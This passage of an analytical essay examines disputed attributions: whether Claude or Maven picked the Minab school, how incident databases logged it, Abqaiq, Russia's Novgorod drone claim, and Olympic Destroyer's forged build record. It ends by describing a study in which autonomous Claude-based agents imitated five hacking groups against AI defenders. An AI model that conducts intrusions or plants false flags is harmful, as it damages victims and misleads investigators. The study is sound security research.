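The claim that Claude had chosen the school spread within days. Albergotti attributed some of its appeal to earlier reports that the US military had used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Neither was evidence about Minab. Supporters of the claim could show only that Claude was part of a system the military used in the campaign, which means Claude could have contributed to the strike but doesn't establish that it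 did.

Some critics were more careful. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cited senior officials who said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Their account confirms that Maven played a large role in the campaign but does not link it to any one building.

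American investigators had themselves examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, according to The New York Times. The newspaper added that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. This distinction is smaller than it sounds, because a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it.

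On 18 March, Albergotti reported the opposite accusation. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the analysts who compile target lists, saying these analysts had failed to notice changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reported that Claude had apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target.

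The human explanation fits the preliminary inquiry much better than the story about Claude. But Albergotti's sources mostly explained what would normally have happened, which was not enough to support the article's conclusion that blaming AI had "turned out to be wrong". The article quoted Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software. He nevertheless warned that staff could come to rely too much on a machine's output and cut short their own review.

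Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in more information than people can. That may be true of a program that searches the internet or compares images from different years, but it isn't true of one that works from the same outdated record as everyone else.

### Bypassed warnings and a missing note

Later reports made it harder to blame either the analysts or the software alone. CNN reported in July that people had bypassed warnings in the platform that held the targets, which points towards human error. How serious the error was depends on what the warnings were about. If the same warning appeared beside hundreds of old but valid targets, users would soon have started clicking past it, and the people who designed or configured the system would share the blame. Bypassing a warning that specifically identified a possible civilian building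 would be much harder to excuse.

An official told CNN, in a report that Egypt Independent republished, that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. One of them involved a note from 2019. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarised, an analyst had recorded changes at the Minab site, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems were not connected. Bloomberg also reported that the note had stayed in a separate tool.

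If these accounts are right, someone in American intelligence spotted the problem about seven years before the strike. It would then be unfair to say that analysts simply overlooked the school, and misleading to say that Claude or Maven ignored the note, because it would never have reached them. Responsibility would extend to whoever left the tools unconnected and whoever allowed an old record to stay in use without rechecking it.

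Bloomberg reported a larger role for the software. According to EconoTimes's October summary of its reporting, Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Bloomberg also reported that staff had trusted the system too much. This counts against the claim that AI had nothing to do with the strike, but it does not show that Claude chose the school, since Maven contains other software that could have produced the recommendation.

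On 23 October, David Petraeus, a retired US general and former CENTCOM commander, said that AI had helped with targeting but that a human had probably made the final decision. This is an informed opinion about how the military works, not evidence from the inquiry. It is compatible with Bloomberg's report, since the human may have quickly approved Maven's recommendation.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The company has an obvious commercial interest in denying fault, but the statement may be accurate, since the public has seen no log showing a malfunction. Even so, software can work as intended and still contribute to a disaster, for example by presenting an old record as if it were as reliable as a new one.

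Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more limited statement, according to a June report in The Next Web. He said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His not knowing is plausible, since Claude runs inside a customer's military system. His statement leaves open whether Claude summarised a document about the site and, if so, whether the summary left anything out.

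Whether Maven helped to cause the strike depends on what would have happened without it. If the school was already on CENTCOM's list for the first day and Maven merely displayed it, officers would probably have attacked it anyway. If Maven moved an old, low-priority site up the list, it helped to cause the strike, even though people had supplied the bad data. If staff would have checked the site by hand but skipped the check because Maven recommended the target, the software and the way people used it both contributed. The Washington Post reported in March that the school had been on a US target list. This makes it less likely that AI found the target from scratch, but does not show which of the other explanations is right.

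### How incident databases recorded the strike

Researchers and policymakers use databases of AI incidents to learn what goes wrong and how often. Two of these databases recorded the early accusation in ways that could mislead anyone who counted entries without reading them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news articles. The machine-written summary of its entry, *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, attributes a fatal targeting error to a US military AI system, "reportedly Claude". The word "reportedly" qualifies only the system's name, and the summary presents the claim that AI caused the error as fact.

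The same page contradicts itself by giving the type of harm as physical death but classifying the event as a "hazard", meaning something that could lead to harm, on the grounds that no direct harm has occurred. The page lists six articles, all from 18 and 19 March, and most concern Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon or the risks of military AI in general. According to the monitor's descriptions, only one attributed the deaths to an error involving Claude. The explanation for the whole entry matches word for word the explanation for a different article, about the quarrel. The software apparently grouped stories that had Claude in common, then took the summary from one and the classification from another.

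The OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's information as the OECD's official view, but that warning is easily lost when someone copies the headline or downloads the data. The entry also lists none of the reports that had by then blamed outdated intelligence.

The AI Incident Database, which people edit, has a carefully titled entry on the strike. *Incident 1492* describes a "purportedly" AI-enabled system that was "reportedly implicated" in the strike, calls Palantir and Anthropic "alleged" developers, and mentions the possible use of outdated data. Further down the page, however, an automatic classification gives "AI" as the main cause and puts the strike under a lack of capability or robustness. The entry is based on two press reports, one of which is a Guardian article whose headline calls the truth "far more worrying" than the story that blamed AI.

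A researcher who reads the whole page will see that the cause is disputed, but one who downloads the classifications and counts incidents caused by AI will include Minab. If that researcher also finds the strike in the OECD's data, the two entries may look like independent confirmation, although both summarize press coverage. A field marking the cause as disputed, with the date of the last review, would prevent much of this confusion.

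The AI Incident Database also lists reports of an error in the opposite direction, in which two chatbots, Gemini and Grok, misidentified a genuine photograph of the graves in Minab as a picture of an unrelated disaster. Here AI did contribute to a false accusation, by giving people a reason to call real evidence fake.

### The records that would settle the AI question

An investigator could answer most of the remaining questions from records that the US military should have, provided that it kept them.

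| Record | What it could show | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions of the site's entry in the intelligence database | What the entry said on 28 February, who last checked it, and whether anything linked it to the 2019 note | DIA |
| History of the target list | When the school building joined the list, and who reviewed it | CENTCOM |
| Maven's recommendation log | Whether the software proposed the site or only displayed it, how highly it ranked, and which data it used | The Pentagon; Palantir may have technical access |
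| Warnings and approvals | What each warning said, who bypassed it, who approved the strike, and how long they spent on it | The Pentagon |
| Prompts to Claude and its outputs | Whether anyone used it on documents about the site, and whether it left out or invented anything | The Pentagon, if the system stored them |

Investigators would need to compare the records by time. Suppose the target list contained the school in 2015, Maven ranked it on 27 February 2026, and an officer approved it after four seconds. The old entry would explain why the school was a possible target, and the log would show that nobody examined it properly before approval. Investigators could test whether Maven's ranking mattered by running the same version of the software on the same data with the recommendation feature turned off and seeing where the school ranked. They could also check how often that officer had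 rejected other recommendations, since someone who had approved hundreds in a row was probably not judging each one separately.

If Maven stored every prompt and none concerned Minab, Claude almost certainly had no direct part in choosing the target. If the logs were incomplete, the lack of such a prompt would not settle the question. Finding one would not prove that Claude was at fault either, because it might have accurately summarised an outdated document.

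Everyone likely to hold the evidence is part of the accused government or supplied its software, so outsiders have had to rely on leaks from people who may want to protect their own agency or company. For example, a DIA official might stress the warnings that CENTCOM bypassed, while a CENTCOM official might stress the DIA's old data.

The investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April, according to CNN. An official told CNN that the later delay was due to a need to examine the failures further. By July, members of Congress were demanding publication, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In November, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not released the findings as of the 26th, almost nine months after the strike.

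## Who sent the drones at Abqaiq and Novgorod

The wreckage at Minab pointed to the sender because only one of the countries at war there is known to have Tomahawks. Investigators can seldom trace drones and cheap cruise missiles this way, since several armies and militias may have the same model. In September 2019 the United States and Saudi Arabia accused Iran of attacking Saudi oil plants, although a Yemeni group had claimed the attack. In December 2025 Russia accused Ukraine of sending drones at a residence of President Vladimir Putin, and Ukraine denied it.

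As far as the evidence shows, the weapons in both cases followed routes that people had entered before launch. The parties disagreed about who sent them or where they were going, not about whether software had picked the targets.

### The attack on Abqaiq and Khurais

Before dawn on 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two sites of the Saudi state oil company, Aramco. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2020), which monitors an arms embargo there, inspected the damage at Saudi Arabia's invitation. At Abqaiq, a plant that prepares crude oil for refining, the panel counted at least 18 drone strikes within nine minutes. At the Khurais oil field, at least four cruise missiles struck four of the five processing towers, all at the same height. Three more missiles crashed in the desert, bringing the total to at least 25 weapons. Aramco's daily output fell from 9.8 million barrels to about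 4.1 million.

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen and was at war with a Saudi-led coalition, claimed the attack almost immediately. Within hours, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Iran and said there was no evidence that the attack had come from Yemen. European powers and Saudi Arabia also blamed Iran, which denied any involvement, The National reported.

The Houthi account did not fit the damage well. Their spokesman first spoke of ten drones. Four days later he described launches from three places, using improved versions of two known Houthi drones and a new type that could drop four bombs. The debris the Panel examined came instead from a delta-winged drone and a cruise missile, and the Houthis had not released a picture of the new drone by the time the Panel reported.

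### Range and direction

To find out whether the weapons could have come from Yemen, the Panel used a rough formula:

range = fuel capacity ÷ fuel burned per hour × speed

The drone's main tank held 25 litres, and its engine burned about 8.2 litres an hour, enough for three hours in the air. At 180 to 210 km an hour, it could fly 540 to 630 km. A government told the Panel that the drone had a second, 10-litre tank, which would raise the range to between 760 and 900 km. The missile could carry up to 212 litres, which would last about 68 minutes and take it about 800 km. Khurais is about 1,000 km from Houthi territory and Abqaiq about 1,200 km.

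These estimates are less certain than they look. One government put the drone's fuel capacity at 60 litres, which by the same formula gives a range of 1,300 to 1,500 km, enough to reach Abqaiq from Yemen. The Panel rejected that figure because it did not believe the fuselage could hold so much fuel. It calculated the missile's range using fuel consumption at maximum thrust. If the engine had burned a sixth less fuel at the same speed, the missile could have reached Khurais.

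The direction of the attack makes up for much of this weakness. Impact points on the tanks and towers showed that the drones reached Abqaiq from the north or north-west. The missiles reached Khurais from the north or north-east, which a surveillance camera confirmed. Weapons from Yemen would have had to fly past their targets and turn back, using still more fuel.

Saudi Arabia was the victim and an accuser, and it had moved the debris to Riyadh before the inspectors arrived. The Panel could not tell whether some engines came from this attack or from one in May. But small metal cubes lodged in the pipes at Khurais matched those in the warhead of a missile that the US Navy later seized at sea. Drone parts that the inspectors saw in November were covered in oil, as one would expect if workers had recovered them from inside the tanks. The damage also showed which side of the storage tanks the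 drones had hit, and a mix-up in the debris could hardly have changed that.

The Panel expressed its conclusion with varying confidence. In the main text it "doubts" that the weapons had the range to come from Houthi territory, while in an annex it concludes outright that the Houthis did not launch the attack. *U.N. Report*, from the United States Institute of Peace, quotes a passage calling them "unlikely to be responsible". In the annex, the Panel also considered whether Houthi forces could have launched from Saudi soil, another country, a ship or an aircraft, and found this highly unlikely. If the Panel was right, the Houthis falsely claimed responsibility. They may have wanted to gain prestige or shield Iran, but neither motive is proven.

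As USIP noted, the Panel stopped short of blaming anyone else.

### Made in Iran, launched from Iran, ordered by Iran

The UN Secretariat, the staff who work for the Secretary-General, had to report on a Security Council resolution that restricted arms transfers from Iran, so it needed to know where the weapons had been made. In June 2020, it assessed in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020) that the missiles and drones "and/or parts thereof" were of Iranian origin.

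The strongest evidence was the sales record for two fuel-pressure sensors from the missiles. Their manufacturer said it had exported the sensors to its distributor in Iran in March 2018. The missiles' jet engine resembled one that Iran had exhibited in 2016, and some of the drone engines resembled an Iranian model shown in 2014. The rear sections of the missiles also matched front sections from the American seizure, including their reference numbers.

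Iran's UN mission said that the Secretariat lacked the expertise for such an investigation and noted that it had relied partly on material seized by the United States, according to Gulf Business. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, spoke of "forged documents", according to Crisis Group. The complaint about the seized material has some force, because the United States was an accuser and also supplied the material for comparison. It has less force against the sensors, which came from the debris of the attacks and were traced by their manufacturer.

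The weapons' origin did not show who had fired them. The same model of missile had hit Abha airport in southern Saudi Arabia that summer, and the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen thought other attacks with these weapons had probably come from Yemen. The debris would contain Iranian parts whether Iranian soldiers or a group armed by Iran had launched the missiles, so finding those parts does little to show which of them did.

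| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence for Abqaiq and Khurais |
|---|---|---|
| Made in Iran | Sales records, serial numbers, matching parts and methods of manufacture | The Secretariat's finding of Iranian origin |
| Launched from Iran | Radar or satellite tracks, remains of a launch site, a flight log with a starting point | Arrival from the north, and ranges too short for Yemen |
| Ordered by Iran | Orders, intercepted calls, testimony, or proof that Iran's own forces carried out the launch | No finding by either UN body |

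Ruling out Yemen made Iran a much stronger suspect, but Iraq is also to the north. Its nearest part is less than 500 km from Abqaiq, within the estimated range of both weapons. A government told the Panel that a flight computer from one of the drones contained a waypoint (a point on a planned route) about 200 km north-west of Abqaiq. The Panel could not verify this, and the waypoint is inside Saudi Arabia, so it marks part of the route, not its start.

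Proof that the weapons were launched from Iran would nearly settle who commanded the attack, because it is hard to imagine anyone but Iran's armed forces firing 25 such weapons from its territory. If a militia had launched them from Iraq, an accuser would still have to show that Iran directed or controlled the operation.

Press reports blurred these distinctions. Bloomberg's *Missiles Used in Saudi Attacks Last Year Came From Iran, UN Says* (2020) described the finding as support for the American charge that Tehran was behind the attack. The finding supports that charge only by confirming that Iran could have supplied the weapons.

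In a later briefing on missiles and drones that the Houthis had used since 2020, a senior UN official again reported Iranian origin but said the UN could not determine when the ballistic missiles had left Iran, according to Crisis Group. Without a date, it is hard to say which legal restrictions a transfer broke.

### Russia's accusation over the Novgorod residence

On 29 December 2025 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Ukraine had launched 91 long-range drones overnight at Putin's residence near Valdai, in the Novgorod region, and that air defences had stopped them all. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, who had just met Donald Trump in Florida to discuss ending the war, called the story a fabrication meant to undermine the talks (Hallam, Hubenko and Tamsut, *Russia says Ukraine attacked Putin's residence, Kyiv denies*, 2025).

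Russia's defence ministry reported that morning that 41 drones had been shot down over the Novgorod region. In the evening it raised the total to 91, adding 49 over the Bryansk region and one over Smolensk, and said all of them had been heading for the residence. The *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 30, 2025* (2025), by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, pointed out that Valdai is some 435 km from the Bryansk border. Bryansk also has military targets that Ukraine had attacked before, so the 49 drones reported there, more than half of the alleged attack, could have been heading somewhere other than the residence.

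ISW is openly hostile to Russia's conduct of the war, but here it was comparing the ministry's own statements. It also found none of the footage that usually follows a Ukrainian long-range strike. Russian opposition and insider sources said that people around Valdai had heard neither drones nor air defences. A small attack over forest at night might go unnoticed, but an attack by dozens of drones is much less likely to. When reporters asked for evidence, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he did not think there should be any.

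According to The Moscow Times (2026), an unnamed US official told The Wall Street Journal that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had found no attack on the residence and had concluded that Ukraine was trying to hit a military target elsewhere in the region. Ukrainska Pravda's *NSA and CIA find no evidence of drone attack on Putin's residence* (2026) quotes the Journal as saying the target was "not close by". If that is correct, the ministry may have shot down real Ukrainian drones over Novgorod, while Russia's leaders lied or were mistaken about where the drones were going.

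Angela Stent, a former US national intelligence officer for Russia, told PBS News Hour that analysts would look closely at the drones' paths. She said the region has defence industries, including drone production, which would give Ukraine a reason to attack it.

The public has not seen the data behind the American assessment. The United States also works with Ukrainian intelligence, so it was not a wholly detached observer. But President Trump had been inclined to believe the Russian version, and said he was "very angry" after Putin told him of the attack by telephone. By 4 January he had changed his mind: "We don't believe that happened, now that we've been able to check." He added that "something happened nearby" (Superville and Madhani, *‘Something happened nearby’*, 2026).

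Russia presented its evidence on 1 January, after the newspaper's report. Admiral Igor Kostyukov, the head of military intelligence, gave a representative of the US military attaché in Moscow a controller from a downed drone, along with what he said was its decoded route. The ministry said the data showed that the drone's final target was "one of the facilities of Putin's residence", according to NV's *Russia claims it handed the U.S. evidence of drone attack*. Trump made his statement three days later, but it isn't clear whether the checks he mentioned included the controller.

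Russia has since repeated the charge, but no known independent finding supports it. In June 2026, according to the Russian regional outlet Yuzhny Federalny, Putin said that Kyiv had known he would be away and that Ukrainian representatives had later confirmed this. In August, Deputy Foreign Minister Mikhail Galuzin told RIA Novosti that Ukraine's involvement was obvious.

### What a stored route can show

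A long-range drone's navigation unit usually holds a list of coordinates, which the autopilot follows in order. If the last pair of coordinates matches a building at Valdai, the list describes a flight to that building. The memory may also hold a flight log, which shows how far the drone got. Kostyukov's "routing data" sounds like the planned route, not a log.

An investigator would have to connect such a file to the event before relying on it. Russia had shot down many Ukrainian drones by then, so having a real Ukrainian controller proves little. Someone could have taken one from an older wreck and written a new route into it, or altered only the last coordinates. A chain of custody, a record of who held a piece of evidence from its collection to its use, would make faking evidence this way harder. It should begin with photographs of the wreck on the ground with the controller still in place,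 and list everyone who handled the controller afterwards.

The wreckage should match Russia's account. Serial numbers on the controller and airframe might show that the two belong together, and damage to the controller should be consistent with the crash. The crash site should lie on or near the stored route. As in the Zaporizhzhia case, outsiders would also need the complete memory. In this case, they would use it to repeat Russia's decoding and look for files written after the crash.

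Radar or satellite data from someone other than Russia could then show whether a drone had flown that route that night. A track that matched the file's unusual turns would be strong evidence that the file was authentic, because a forger would have had to know the track. A track towards a factory elsewhere in the region would be strong evidence against the file. Even an authentic file from one drone would not show where the other 90 were going.

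Russia could have handed over the same kind of controller data whether its accusation was true or invented, so the data alone give outsiders little reason to change their minds. None of this proves that the data were forged. The waypoint from Abqaiq was just as unverified, but the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen had already worked out the direction of attack from the damage, without relying on the waypoint.

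### Why uncrewed weapons are easier to deny

A downed drone, unlike a crewed aircraft, has no pilot to question or put on trial. In May 1960 the United States claimed that an aircraft lost over the Soviet Union had been studying the weather, but the Soviet government discredited the claim by revealing that it had the pilot, Francis Gary Powers.

A drone's parts may also come from all over the world. Among the debris of the delta-winged drones, the Panel found Japanese flow monitors, Swedish ignition coils, an Irish carburettor and a South Korean servo motor. Exporters and customs officers had little reason to stop such goods, most of which are not classified as weapons or even as having a military use. The drones' engines were apparently unlicensed copies of a British model, and the missiles' engines of a Czech one, so an investigator who went by design alone could have accused Britain or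 the Czech Republic.

Investigators can often trace even parts that anyone can buy, because many carry serial or batch numbers and manufacturers keep sales records. They traced sensors from the missiles to Iran this way. Someone had tried to remove the markings from a small Swiss motor in one of the missiles, but the inspectors could still read a number. Copied parts also differ from the originals. The missile engines, for example, had a rough casting and yellow finish that distinguished them from the Czech originals. The more often an attacker uses a model, the more debris investigators have to compare. A denial must also be consistent with the weapon's range and direction of arrival, which do not depend on who made the parts.

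Ordering an attack is easier to deny than supplying the hardware, because investigators can sometimes trace a sensor's serial number to a distributor in Tehran but can't use it to determine who gave the order to fire.

The lack of a pilot on board also helps a false accuser. If Russia had claimed to have shot down 91 crewed aircraft, people would have asked to see the crews. With drones, it could give a total, change the breakdown during the day, and leave the question of debris to the military.

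### From accusation to force

International law forbids a state to use force against another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. An accusation can therefore supply the legal justification for an attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (Leys) examines how this could go wrong in a crisis between states that are not yet fighting. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike before it has been hit, but only if the need is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means". The state then has to decide quickly whether an attack is under way and who is behind it.

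An automated system can misidentify a threat on its own. Leys describes an American warning system in the 1950s that mistook a flock of geese for Soviet missiles, and Patriot air defence batteries that mistook American and British jets for hostile targets on three occasions in 2003. A third party can also cause such an error deliberately. Israel's Harpy drone looks for radar signals and dives at their source, so a militant group could put a radar on a school roof to make it strike first. In a crisis between two states, an outsider might use the same method to make one appear to have attacked the other.

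People make such mistakes too, and sometimes catch them. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The crew thought they were under attack and considered firing a nuclear torpedo, but the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, did not believe it and refused to consent. Leys asks what would have happened if a computer had made the decision. One proposed safeguard would require autonomous weapons, in some circumstances, to take a first hit before shooting back, which would give people time to find out what had happened.

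That rule would not help when a government invents an accusation. Leys also argues that people who believe they are victims of unlawful violence are more willing to fight. This is true even if the violence never took place, so a leader who wants to escalate has a reason to encourage that belief.

Russia and Ukraine were already at war in December 2025, so Moscow used the drone story to justify a tougher negotiating position and a missile strike, not as a legal ground for starting a war. Peskov said that Russia would "harden" its position but would not withdraw from the talks. On 9 January 2026 Russia fired an Oreshnik, a nuclear-capable ballistic missile, at the Lviv region in western Ukraine. The defence ministry called the strike a response to the attack on the residence, according to Meduza's *Russia hits gas field near Lviv in Oreshnik ballistic missile strike* (2026). By then both Ukraine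 and Trump had rejected the claim (Michigan Public, 2026).

The two sides also disagreed about the missile's target. Ukrainian investigators said it was civilian infrastructure. Three days after the strike, Russia said it was an aircraft repair plant, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Claims Oreshnik Missile Struck Aircraft Repair Plant in Lviv Region* (2026).

Russia might well have fired the missile without the accusation. It had used an Oreshnik against Ukraine once before and was bombarding the country regularly, so the accusation may have been only the public justification. ISW had suggested in December that the Kremlin might use the alleged attack to justify rejecting peace proposals. Russia repeated its demands, which fits that reading, but it had been making them since 2021.

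Eleven days passed between the alleged attack on the residence and the strike on Lviv. After Abqaiq, the UN Panel took more than four months to report that the Houthis had not launched the weapons, and the Secretariat took almost nine months to report where the weapons were made.

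## Planted evidence in cyberattacks, from Olympic Destroyer to AI imitation

Investigators at Abqaiq could read serial numbers on the debris and use the damage to work out where the weapons had come from. Investigators examining a hacked computer find mostly data, which the attacker may have written or altered. In February 2018, the attackers who disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea exploited this by making their malicious software, Olympic Destroyer, look North Korean. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents imitate five known hacking groups and concluded that AI undermines the practice of recognising such groups by their methods.

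The Olympic malware was a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. It needed no instructions once the attackers released it, but it followed fixed rules. The AI agents were more autonomous because they planned the attack themselves after a person gave them a goal.

### How analysts identify an attacker

Analysts compare a new intrusion with old ones. Cisco Talos, the network equipment maker's security research arm, lists what they look at: the attacker's usual methods, known as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs); the choice of victims; the infrastructure, such as rented servers; the malware; and indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that others can look for, such as an address or a file.

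A trace is strong evidence only if few others could have left it. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, give the example of Stuxnet and the spying program Duqu, which shared important code that was not widely available. Researchers were therefore reasonably certain that the same people had written both. Code that anyone can download is much weaker evidence of who used it. Working hours and language can also be clues. American prosecutors noted that a group of alleged Chinese military hackers kept Shanghai office hours and switched off their control servers at lunchtime, and the program Careto contained Spanish slang. Rid and Buchanan warn that both clues are easy to fake.

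Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. Technical analysts establish how the attackers got in and what they did. Operational analysts ask what sort of attacker could have carried out the attack and what preparation it took. Senior officials and analysts then judge who was responsible and why. The answers usually become less certain from one level to the next, because a log may show how an intruder entered but rarely why. Rid and Buchanan therefore treat attribution as a matter of degree, contrary to the common view that a case is either solved or unsolvable. They want governments and companies to publish their findings in terms of probability.

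They also argue that "attribution is what states make of it", meaning that governments decide how much effort to put in and when the evidence is good enough to act on. That is a fair description of how governments behave, but letting them set their own standard gives the accused little protection, since a government under pressure may settle for evidence that no court would accept.

The range of sources matters as much as the quality of any one trace. In 1998 American officials discovered a long series of intrusions, later named Moonlight Maze, into the networks of the Pentagon, NASA and other bodies. Military investigators started with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and overhead pictures of suspect buildings to check for recently installed communications equipment. Together these sources let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government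 with reasonable certainty, but private companies seldom have a comparable range of sources.

Having more sources does not remove investigators' prejudices. Rid and Buchanan give the hypothetical example of Saudi investigators who discover that local Shia activists attacked Aramco and then assume, without evidence, that Iran ordered it.

### The suspects after the opening ceremony

Shortly before the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018, the Olympic attack shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky reported in *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* that the attack also disabled the ski gates and lifts at a nearby resort. Kaspersky obtained access to a server at a hotel there. The attackers had broken in by 6 February and explored the network by hand before releasing the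 worm, which stole passwords, used them to spread, and wiped files on shared drives.

Within days, security companies had found links to several groups. Talos and Kaspersky reviewed these links and found most of them weak.

| Suspect | Trace in the Olympic malware | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus, a North Korean group | A file name and a way of wiping files much like those in the group's earlier malware | Published reports had described both, so anyone could copy them |
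| APT3, a Chinese group | 18.5% of the code shared with a password-stealing tool the group had used | The group's tool was based on Mimikatz, a free program |
| APT10, a Chinese group | A function for making encryption keys, previously seen only in this group's malware | It was a single function, which someone else could have copied |
| The makers of NotPetya, a destructive worm of 2017 | Similar ways of stealing passwords, spreading and deleting backups | Some of the tools were public, and the code differed |

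Intezer, an Israeli company, announced the Chinese links on 12 February. Microsoft's security team said that the worm used a known exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, but withdrew the claim a couple of days later. Talos found that the worm loaded data structures from a related exploit but never used them. The attackers may have planted the structures as bait, or may have abandoned a planned feature. Recorded Future took the safer course in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*, reporting small overlaps with many unrelated groups but blaming none of them.

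About two weeks later, The Washington Post reported that Russian military spies were responsible, citing two anonymous US officials. Kaspersky complained that such articles "only spread rumors". Readers could not check the officials' account, but the formal charges later matched it.

### The forged build record

Microsoft's standard programming tools write a hidden record, called a Rich header, into the programs they produce. It lists the tools used to build the program and how many components each contributed. Programmers rarely think about it, so analysts sometimes use it as a fingerprint.

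The record in the Olympic malware's file-wiping component was identical to one in a known Lazarus file. Kaspersky's comparison software found a perfect match, and no overlap with any other clean or malicious file the company had seen. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* acknowledges that this initially led the company's researchers towards blaming Lazarus.

The search showed that other authors rarely produce the same record by accident, but it could not rule out deliberate copying.

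The researchers became suspicious because other details did not fit Lazarus. The group had protected its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters and never stored them in the protected program, while the Olympic worm used the password "123" and stored it in its own code. North Korea also had no obvious reason to sabotage a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending.

Kaspersky compared the record with the program it was supposed to describe. According to the record, the programmer had used Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft package from 1998. But the program referred to a Microsoft library that did not exist when that package came out, and it began with start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. Kaspersky then built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version and got a completely different record. The original record correctly described the Lazarus file, from which someone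 had copied it.

A second copy of the malware, whose build record appeared genuine, supported this conclusion. It was timestamped less than two hours after the attack began, and it no longer waited an hour before shutting computers down. The attackers had apparently rushed out this faster version before the ceremony and forgotten to forge its build record. The timestamp could also be false, but the mismatch in the original file is convincing without the second copy.

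Proof that the fingerprint was forged removed the best evidence against Lazarus but did not point to another culprit. Lazarus could in theory have planted a faulty imitation of its own fingerprint, but Kaspersky thought this unlikely because the plan would have depended on guessing how skilled the investigators were. One Kaspersky researcher did not know who the attackers were but was certain they had inserted the fingerprint to implicate Lazarus, SBS reported. Kaspersky noted that the attackers had used the same commercial hosting and privacy services as Sofacy, a Russian-language group also called Fancy Bear or APT28. Since anyone can buy such services, Kaspersky acknowledged that someone might be framing Sofacy.

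Any competent analyst with the two files can repeat the comparison behind Kaspersky's central finding. Readers therefore do not have to trust the company to accept it, even though Kaspersky's reluctance to blame Russia might look suspicious because it is a Russian company.

### The case against Russian military intelligence

On 19 October 2020, more than two and a half years after the attack, the United States and Britain blamed Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Security companies call this unit Sandworm. According to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), a grand jury had indicted six of the unit's officers, and two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, had developed parts of both NotPetya and the Olympic malware. Prosecutors said the motive was that Russia's athletes could not compete under their own flag because of a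 state-sponsored doping programme. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, the indictment alleges that the hackers wrote the code to look like the work of Lazarus.

The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) says that the unit posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had "high confidence" that the unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible. Rid and Buchanan recommend this language of probability, but the statement gives too little of the underlying evidence for readers to work out how the agency arrived at the figure.

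The American case is unusually specific because it names people and alleges what each of them did. Google, Cisco, Facebook, Twitter and several governments helped the investigators. British intelligence was among the helpers, so the American and British findings are not independent. The department did not explain in its announcement how investigators connected the code to the officers. It also stressed that the charges are only accusations, and no court has tested them. Moscow has repeatedly denied allegations of Russian hacking, according to The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics*.

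If the charges are correct, the resemblance to NotPetya pointed to the right group, though it had looked no stronger as evidence than the links to China. Kaspersky's clue about Sofacy pointed to the right intelligence service but the wrong unit. Analysts could not tell from the malware alone which of these weak clues to believe.

The forgery did not save its makers from blame, and how much time it gained them is uncertain. The officials who spoke to The Washington Post had named Russia within weeks, so American intelligence may have known early and waited to say so officially. Talos had noted that the organisations with the best evidence are often the least willing to share it, because publication could expose their sources.

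### Five groups imitated by one AI model

The Olympic forgery required knowledge of an obscure part of a program file. Balassone and colleagues wanted to know whether an AI agent could imitate a group's general habits with much less effort. They chose five advanced persistent threats (APTs), the industry's term for organised groups that run long hacking campaigns, often for a state. One was Sandworm, under its other name, APT44, and the agent's instructions for imitating it mentioned the false flags at the Olympics.

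For each group, the researchers wrote a profile based on its page in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE. They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the profile, a starting point and the goal of taking over a test network. The agent then worked for about five and a half hours without human help.

The agents faced AI defenders, which had half an hour to prepare. Each profile attacked two networks, one modelled on a company and one on a military exercise. It attacked each network twice, once against a defender running the same Claude model and once against a defender running a smaller model. There were 20 runs in total.

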